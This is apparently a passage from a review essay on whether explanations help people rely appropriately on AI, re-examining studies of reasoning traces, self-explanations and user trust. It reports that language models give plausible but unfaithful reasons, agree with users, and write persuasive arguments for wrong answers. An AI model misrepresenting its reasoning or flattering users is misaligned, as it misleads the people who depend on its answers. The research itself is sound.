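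The published tests have mostly measured how people feel about the advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Kocielnik and others in which measures such as an accuracy indicator helped keep people satisfied with an imperfect scheduling assistant. In a 2020 study by Kim and Song, which Morrison and colleagues describe, people found an AI's advice more reasonable when they saw no information about its performance. Those who did see it found the advice more reasonable when the information came before their decision than after. These results show that performance information and its timing can raise or lower acceptance of advice, but not that people accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

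A much larger experiment on radiology reports has the same limit. Its 3,423 participants worked with either a good or a weak model and saw either more or less explanation of its predictions. This design can show whether people think more highly of a better model, which is one part of calibration. But the researchers set out to measure how people perceive such a system, and people could think more highly of a better model without being able to pick out its mistakes.

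Another approach is to make people think before they can accept the model's answer, for example by having them commit to their own first. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) call such measures cognitive forcing functions. The idea is that people avoid the effort of weighing an explanation and treat its mere presence as a good sign. The survey *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) concludes that cognitive forcing would reduce excessive trust and improve joint performance.

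Lower overreliance doesn't necessarily improve joint accuracy. Someone who has committed to an answer may be less willing to change it, so she avoids some of the model's mistakes but also loses its help when she is wrong. Joint accuracy improves only if she rejects more of the model's wrong answers without rejecting too many right ones. An experiment has to count both to show that people are judging the model's answers better, rather than just relying on it less.

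Having people answer before they see the model's answer doesn't fully protect them either. All the participants in Morrison and colleagues' bird identification study did this, and incorrect explanations still misled them. Because nobody skipped this step, the study can't show whether they would have done even worse without it.

The last approach changes the explanation. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the model to give another output. For example, the model would have predicted a price €50,000 lower for a house if its living area had been 95 square metres. An interval-based version gives a range of living areas, such as 90 to 100 square metres, which shows more about how the model behaves for similar houses.

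*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of explanation with 236 people who estimated the prices of Dutch houses. Other participants saw either scores for how much each feature of the house had mattered or no explanation. In the first part of the experiment, everyone saw the model's prediction before estimating the true price. The table shows how much each explanation changed people's errors, in standard deviations, compared with no explanation.

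| Explanation | Change in error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of each feature | −0.10 | .16 |
| Counterfactual with single values | −0.12 | .08 |
| Counterfactual with intervals | −0.16 | below .05 |

Only the intervals made a significant difference. Röber and colleagues claim in the abstract that intervals are clearly superior to the other explanations, but the three estimates are close together, and they found no significant differences between the types of explanation. The explanations also didn't help people predict the model's output for new houses.

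In the final part, people read a description of a house and chose whether they or the model should estimate its price. Those who had seen interval explanations chose the model more often than those who had seen no explanations (p < .01), though not when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house. Choosing the model was probably right on average, since people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. But they chose without seeing an explanation of the model's estimate for that house, so the result measures a general willingness to hand over the task. Röber and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to vary the model's accuracy to find out whether the extra trust was warranted. They could include a type of house that the model prices badly and see whether people choose to estimate those prices themselves.

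## What changes when a language model writes its own explanations?

Most of the explanations in the experiments so far came from separate software or from the researchers. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes its own explanations. It usually gives reasons for an answer even when nobody asks for them, and many recent models also write a reasoning trace, which is a long piece of working before the answer.

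A highlight on a dog's lead is meant to show what influenced the model. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that a language model's explanation usually supports the answer instead, and that this support need not be what led the model to the answer. They suggest that this comes from training. Developers adjust language models to produce the responses people prefer, and people tend to prefer longer and more detailed ones. In the opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call the resulting self-explanations highly plausible but "questionably faithful".

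If nearly every answer comes with a good-looking reason, that reason is weak evidence that the answer is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and gives an odd reason for 2% of its right answers and 5% of its wrong ones. About 71% of the answers with good-looking reasons are then right, compared with 70% of all answers.

| | Odd reason | Reasonable-looking reason | Total |
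|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 14 | 686 | 700 |
| Wrong answer | 15 | 285 | 300 |
| Total | 29 | 971 | 1,000 |

An odd reason is still a useful warning, because 52% of answers with odd reasons are wrong (15 of 29), compared with 30% of all answers. But someone who rejects only the answers with odd reasons will catch just 15 of the 300 errors. The other 285 come with reasons that look reasonable, and 29% of answers with such reasons are wrong, which is barely below the overall rate.

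### Does the text describe how the model reached its answer?

Herrewijnen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt a language model's explanations of its own answers. The model writes an explanation by the same process as the answer, and it has no record of how it produced the answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, so the model may explain a different decision from the one the user wanted to understand. Language models also tend to agree with their users, so the reasons they give may fit the user's beliefs better than the facts.

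Deleting the words an explanation names is a poor test of faithfulness here. The same model can answer the same question differently on two runs, and removing a comma can change its output. A model can also keep its answer when one would expect a change. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite language models that still labelled texts as positive or negative after researchers had removed every word that expressed a feeling. When deleting the named words makes no difference, the explanation may have been unfaithful, or the damaged text may have made the model behave unusually.

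Readers can also check whether each step in a reasoning trace follows from the last. For *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), researchers took models' correct answers to maths problems, used a language model to find those that relied on at least one clearly illogical step, and then reviewed the responses by hand. When an illogical argument ends in the right answer, it suggests that the written steps did not produce the answer on their own, although luck could explain some cases. The researchers compared three pairs of similar models, from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Qwen. In each pair, the model that writes a long trace before answering relied on illogical steps less often. The researchers treat their rates as lower bounds because they had only 215 problems and kept only the correct responses.

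The bad reasons behind these correct answers don't necessarily look bad. In the examples from Anthropic's Claude, the illogical step was subtle, and a reader would have to follow the mathematics closely to notice it. But when the researchers asked the strongest models, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to judge their own responses, both classed the same steps as clearly illogical.

### Five ways to present an exam answer

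*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how people respond to this kind of text when they can't easily check the answer. The researchers recruited high school graduates online and gave them maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. DeepSeek R1, whose full traces are available, supplied the answers.

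Each person saw eight problems, four that R1 had answered correctly and four that it had got wrong. Four were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random. For each problem, people first said whether they could solve it, and those who said they could had to give their answer. Then they saw R1's answer and judged whether it was correct. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgement, on top of $3 base pay.

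The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups, which saw different things alongside the answer:

- nothing else
- R1's full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace, which another model had written
- an argument that the answer was correct, from a third model
- arguments for and against the answer, also from the third model

R1 itself wrote only the trace, but the summary is closer to what most people see, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a shortened version of the trace.

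One of the problems asked for the value of this integral:

∫ x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) dx, from −π/2 to π/2

R1 correctly answered π²/4 − 2. The argument for this answer is that x² cos x has the same value at x and −x, so the integral equals that of x² cos x from 0 to π/2, which standard methods can solve. The argument against it lists mistakes that someone might make but R1 did not, such as a wrong sign that would turn the answer into π²/4 + 2. A model that has to argue against an answer will find something to write even when the answer is right, so this format could in principle have made people reject good answers along with bad ones.

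The table shows how often each group accepted R1's answers.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

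(The percentages in the first and last rows fit groups of 24, not 25.)

### Do reasoning traces persuade people of wrong answers?

According to the paper's abstract, traces and one-sided arguments "increase user acceptance of LLM predictions regardless of their correctness". The paper's figures do not support this claim for traces. People who saw traces accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but about the same number of wrong ones.

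The paper also reports precision and recall, which provide a check. Recall is the share of right answers that people accepted, and precision is the share of accepted answers that were right. Because half of R1's answers were right,

share of wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

| What people saw | Recall | Precision | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.3% | 0.609 × 0.467 / 0.533 ≈ 53% |
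| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 57.9% | 0.760 × 0.421 / 0.579 ≈ 55% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 56.2% | 0.750 × 0.438 / 0.562 ≈ 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 59.1% | 0.677 × 0.409 / 0.591 ≈ 47% |

These rates differ slightly from those the paper gives directly, but the pattern is the same. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by at most two. The one-sided argument fits the headline better because it raised acceptance of both, though much more for right answers.

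Two other claims in the paper conflict with its figures. It states that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust, meaning the share of accepted answers that were wrong, compared with no explanation. But that share was 47.3% for people who saw only the answer and lower in every other group (41.9% with traces and 43.9% with one-sided arguments). The paper also states that only the arguments for and against led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did, but people who saw summaries also did both.

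Palod and colleagues tested every group against the one that saw arguments for and against. They never tested traces against the answer alone, so their significance tests can't confirm the headline claim, which depends on that comparison. Apart from ratings of helpfulness, two of their tests were significant. People who saw arguments for and against judged R1's answers more accurately than people who saw only the answer (p = .032), and they accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw the one-sided argument (p = .017). Both results are uncertain, because the paper's confidence intervals for the raw differences between the groups include zero. Arguments for and against were not significantly better than traces on either measure.

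We can approximate the missing comparison from the published counts. If we treat every judgement as independent, traces significantly raised acceptance of right answers (p ≈ .03). For wrong answers, the 95% interval for the change in acceptance runs from a 14-point drop to a 14-point rise, so traces could have made people noticeably more gullible without this study detecting it. Traces could also have made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the gap between the two acceptance rates grew from 6 points to 21, but that increase isn't significant either (p ≈ .13).

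The best format also depends on how often the model is right. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose a model accuracy of 50%, because people who accept everything from a nearly perfect model will judge nearly all its answers correctly whatever format they see. If the model were right 90% of the time and people still accepted right and wrong answers at the rates in the first table, they would judge 59% of its answers correctly with the answer alone, 72% with traces and 66% with arguments for and against. Doubting a model causes more mistakes when it is usually right, as does overruling it because of an odd highlight. Real users would probably learn to accept more from such a model, so these figures only show the direction of the change.

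### Traces that people found unhelpful

After each judgement, Palod and colleagues asked whether the explanation had helped the participant understand how the model reached its answer. Participants called the trace helpful 56.5% of the time, less often than any other format, although it was the only text that came from R1's own working. They called the one-sided argument, which a different model had written after the fact, helpful 83% of the time.

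The answers come close to showing what people do when a language model's reasons don't make sense to them, though an unhelpful trace isn't quite the same as an unreasonable one. Readers can recover the counts from the percentages in the paper.

| | Trace helped | Trace did not help |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judgements | 113 | 87 |
| R1's answer was wrong | 51 (45%) | 49 (56%) |
| Right answers accepted | 55 of 62 (89%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
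| Wrong answers accepted | 43 of 51 (84%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

When the trace made sense to them, people accepted nearly every answer, including 84% of the wrong ones. When it didn't, they rejected most of the wrong answers but also almost half of the right ones. In those 87 cases, R1 was right 44% of the time and people's judgements were right 67% of the time, so their suspicion made them more accurate than accepting every answer would have.

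The unhelpful traces contained somewhat more errors than the helpful ones, but the difference could easily be chance, and it was smaller still for summaries (53% against 48%). People also rated the trace after deciding whether the answer was correct, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had rejected the answer. To find out whether confusing traces cause distrust, researchers would have to give people a clear trace or a confusing one for the same answer.

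### When readers notice a bad reason

People may miss a bad reason because they have no better one to compare it with. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters getting help with headlines from AI assistants. The assistants' responses came with 11 styles of explanation. For some, the researchers had told the model to give a false reason for its suggestion.

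When people rated each response by itself, the style of explanation made no significant difference to how competent, useful or trustworthy they found the response (p = .60 for trust), and most ratings were favourable. They ranked responses with false reasons lower when comparing responses side by side, but still above those that offered only an assurance that the assistant had thought carefully about its answer.

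The participants couldn't tell that the false reasons were unfaithful, so they probably ranked them lower for being less convincing. Sharma and colleagues also assumed that the model's ordinary explanations were true, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The result is about plausibility, and it suggests that side-by-side comparison makes people more sensitive to it, but chatbot users usually see one response at a time. A headline has no right answer, so the study can't show whether comparison would help anyone catch a mistake.

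A reader can notice a contradiction within an explanation without seeing a second response or knowing much about the subject. An explanation might list three Olympic Games for Paris and two for Tokyo, then conclude that Tokyo has hosted more often. Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT, and found that participants took contradictions as a sign that the system was unreliable. They then ran an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of an invented assistant called Theta. They varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it included links to sources.

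| Feature of the response | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Higher | Higher |
| Links to sources | Higher, but less so than with explanations | Lower |
| Explanation that contradicts itself | Not part of the comparison | Lower than with a consistent explanation or none |

The first row is consistent with the effect of one-sided arguments on exam answers, and it comes from a larger, preregistered experiment. The last row is less certain because Kim and colleagues used naturally occurring contradictions instead of planting them, and only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had any. Those three may also have differed from the other nine in other ways.

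The sources helped even though people clicked on a link only 22–28% of the time (a figure from the summary of the experiment in *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). Kim and colleagues had checked the sources for quality, but chatbots sometimes cite inaccurate or invented sources, and links that nobody opens could lend those answers false authority.

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) found that people gave deliberately misleading explanations of wrong answers most of the trust they gave honest explanations, so warning people about persuasive text in general may not be enough.

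### Giving people the evidence

Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend that people treat self-explanations as arguments to check, since the explanations may not describe how the model works. In medicine, for example, a language model could present the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. They also insist that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This is hard to reconcile with their recommendation, because a valid proof shows that its conclusion is true even if the model found the conclusion another way. Faithfulness matters when a user wants to predict how the model will behave on the next case, or when the argument depends on claims the user can't check.

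Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to evaluate eight factual claims. One was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, a language model gave a verdict and a percentage for how certain it was. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group also saw a written explanation of the verdict, a second saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third saw neither. Everyone could check the claim by opening the two documents on which the model had based its verdict, without leaving the page. They had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

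| What people saw | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 73% | 36% |
| With an explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| With an explanation of the certainty | 71% | 32% |

People were much better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones than the exam participants had been, and the type of explanation made no significant difference (p = .16). They said they had based 68% of their decisions partly on the documents and 52% partly on the explanation, and 64% of them opened both documents for every claim. (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this study, so the two count as one piece of evidence.)

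Warren and colleagues conclude that written explanations don't necessarily cause overreliance when people have the evidence. This is plausible, but everyone in the study had the evidence. Without a group that had explanations but no evidence, we can't tell whether the evidence protected people or these explanations would have been harmless anyway. Participants also chose between using a verdict and doing more research, which may have made caution easier than if they had to call the claim true or false.

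Explanations did change how people checked. Participants without a written explanation were more likely to open all the documents (83%, compared with 55–57% of those with one), so some people seem to have used the explanation as a substitute for the evidence. Others compared the explanation with the documents, and one wrote that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." This is the best use of an unreasonable explanation in any of these studies, because the reader had something to check it against. But people who have the documents don't always read them carefully. The researchers had hidden where the documents came from, and some participants found documents more credible just because they contained statistics.

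### When a trace is hard to read

A trace can also be unreasonable simply because people can't follow it. R1 answers the integral problem correctly, but its trace reaches the main result, follows it with "Is that property always valid?", derives it again, and later repeats doubts about conditions it has already checked.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, measured how people rate such traces. They used questions about which events in a passage happened at the same time, and traces from cases where R1 answered correctly. Four groups of 25 people each read five examples. One group saw R1's traces, two saw summaries or explanations that another model had written from them, and the last saw short, correct traces that a program had built by picking out the relevant facts.

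On a five-point scale, R1's traces averaged about 3.4 for qualities such as how easy they were to follow and how well they fitted the facts. The other texts scored between 4.2 and 4.9. Readers also found R1's traces much more demanding and frustrating. The researchers tested only R1's traces against the program's correct ones, and the difference was significant on every measure.

They then trained four small language models on each type of text. R1's traces produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases. The program's traces, which people had liked best, were among the worst for training. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces to improve the model's performance and write separate explanations for users.

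The experiment doesn't show that clear writing makes a model less accurate. R1's traces were long and the summaries had to be under 100 words, so the small models may have learned more from the traces because they contained more. The small models were also learning from a larger one. To measure how readability affects accuracy, researchers would have to train a model to write clearly and see whether its own answers got worse. Bhambri and colleagues also didn't ask whether people trusted the answers, so the ratings they collected show only that people dislike reading the traces.

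Ratings may not even show whether people understand a trace. Someone can find a fluent text easy to follow and still be wrong about what it does. *ReTrace* (2025), a project that turns traces into interactive diagrams, used a more demanding test, asking participants to summarise the model's main strategy, name the step at which it became confident, estimate how much of the trace it spent checking its work, and judge whether the final answer was correct. Such questions can separate understanding from the feeling of understanding, which the exam study could not do by asking whether a trace had helped.

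### What more reasonable-sounding text could cost

Developers could respond to unreadable traces by training models to write ones that people like. The exam study gives a rough idea of the risk. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones. If they had found every trace helpful and kept accepting answers at those rates, they would have accepted 89 of the 100 right answers in that group instead of 75, but also 84 of the 100 wrong ones instead of 54. Their correct judgements would have fallen from 121 of 200 to 105. This estimate assumes that a helpful trace causes acceptance, which the study doesn't establish, and that the new training would not improve the answers themselves.

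Training language models to satisfy users might make their answers worse. Palod and colleagues suspect that this training is why models write persuasive arguments for wrong answers. They cite an experiment in which training models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable and more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. That experiment concerned tone, not reasoning traces, so it is only indirect evidence. Still, the models may resemble classifiers that learn to produce acceptable highlights while relying on the same shortcut.

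Writing a separate explanation for users, as Bhambri and colleagues propose, leaves the trace unchanged but has a similar drawback. The one-sided argument in the exam study was such an explanation, and people found it the most helpful format but accepted more wrong answers with it than with any other. A separate explanation can also be clear even when the trace contains an illogical step, and users who see only the explanation won't see the flaw.

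Developers could also keep the trace and point out its faults. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting contradictions for users, and the strongest models in the maths study could identify illogical steps in their own responses. A chatbot could therefore check each of its own traces and mark the steps that don't follow. Before relying on this, developers would need to know how often it wrongly marks sound steps, and whether people reject right answers because of the marks.
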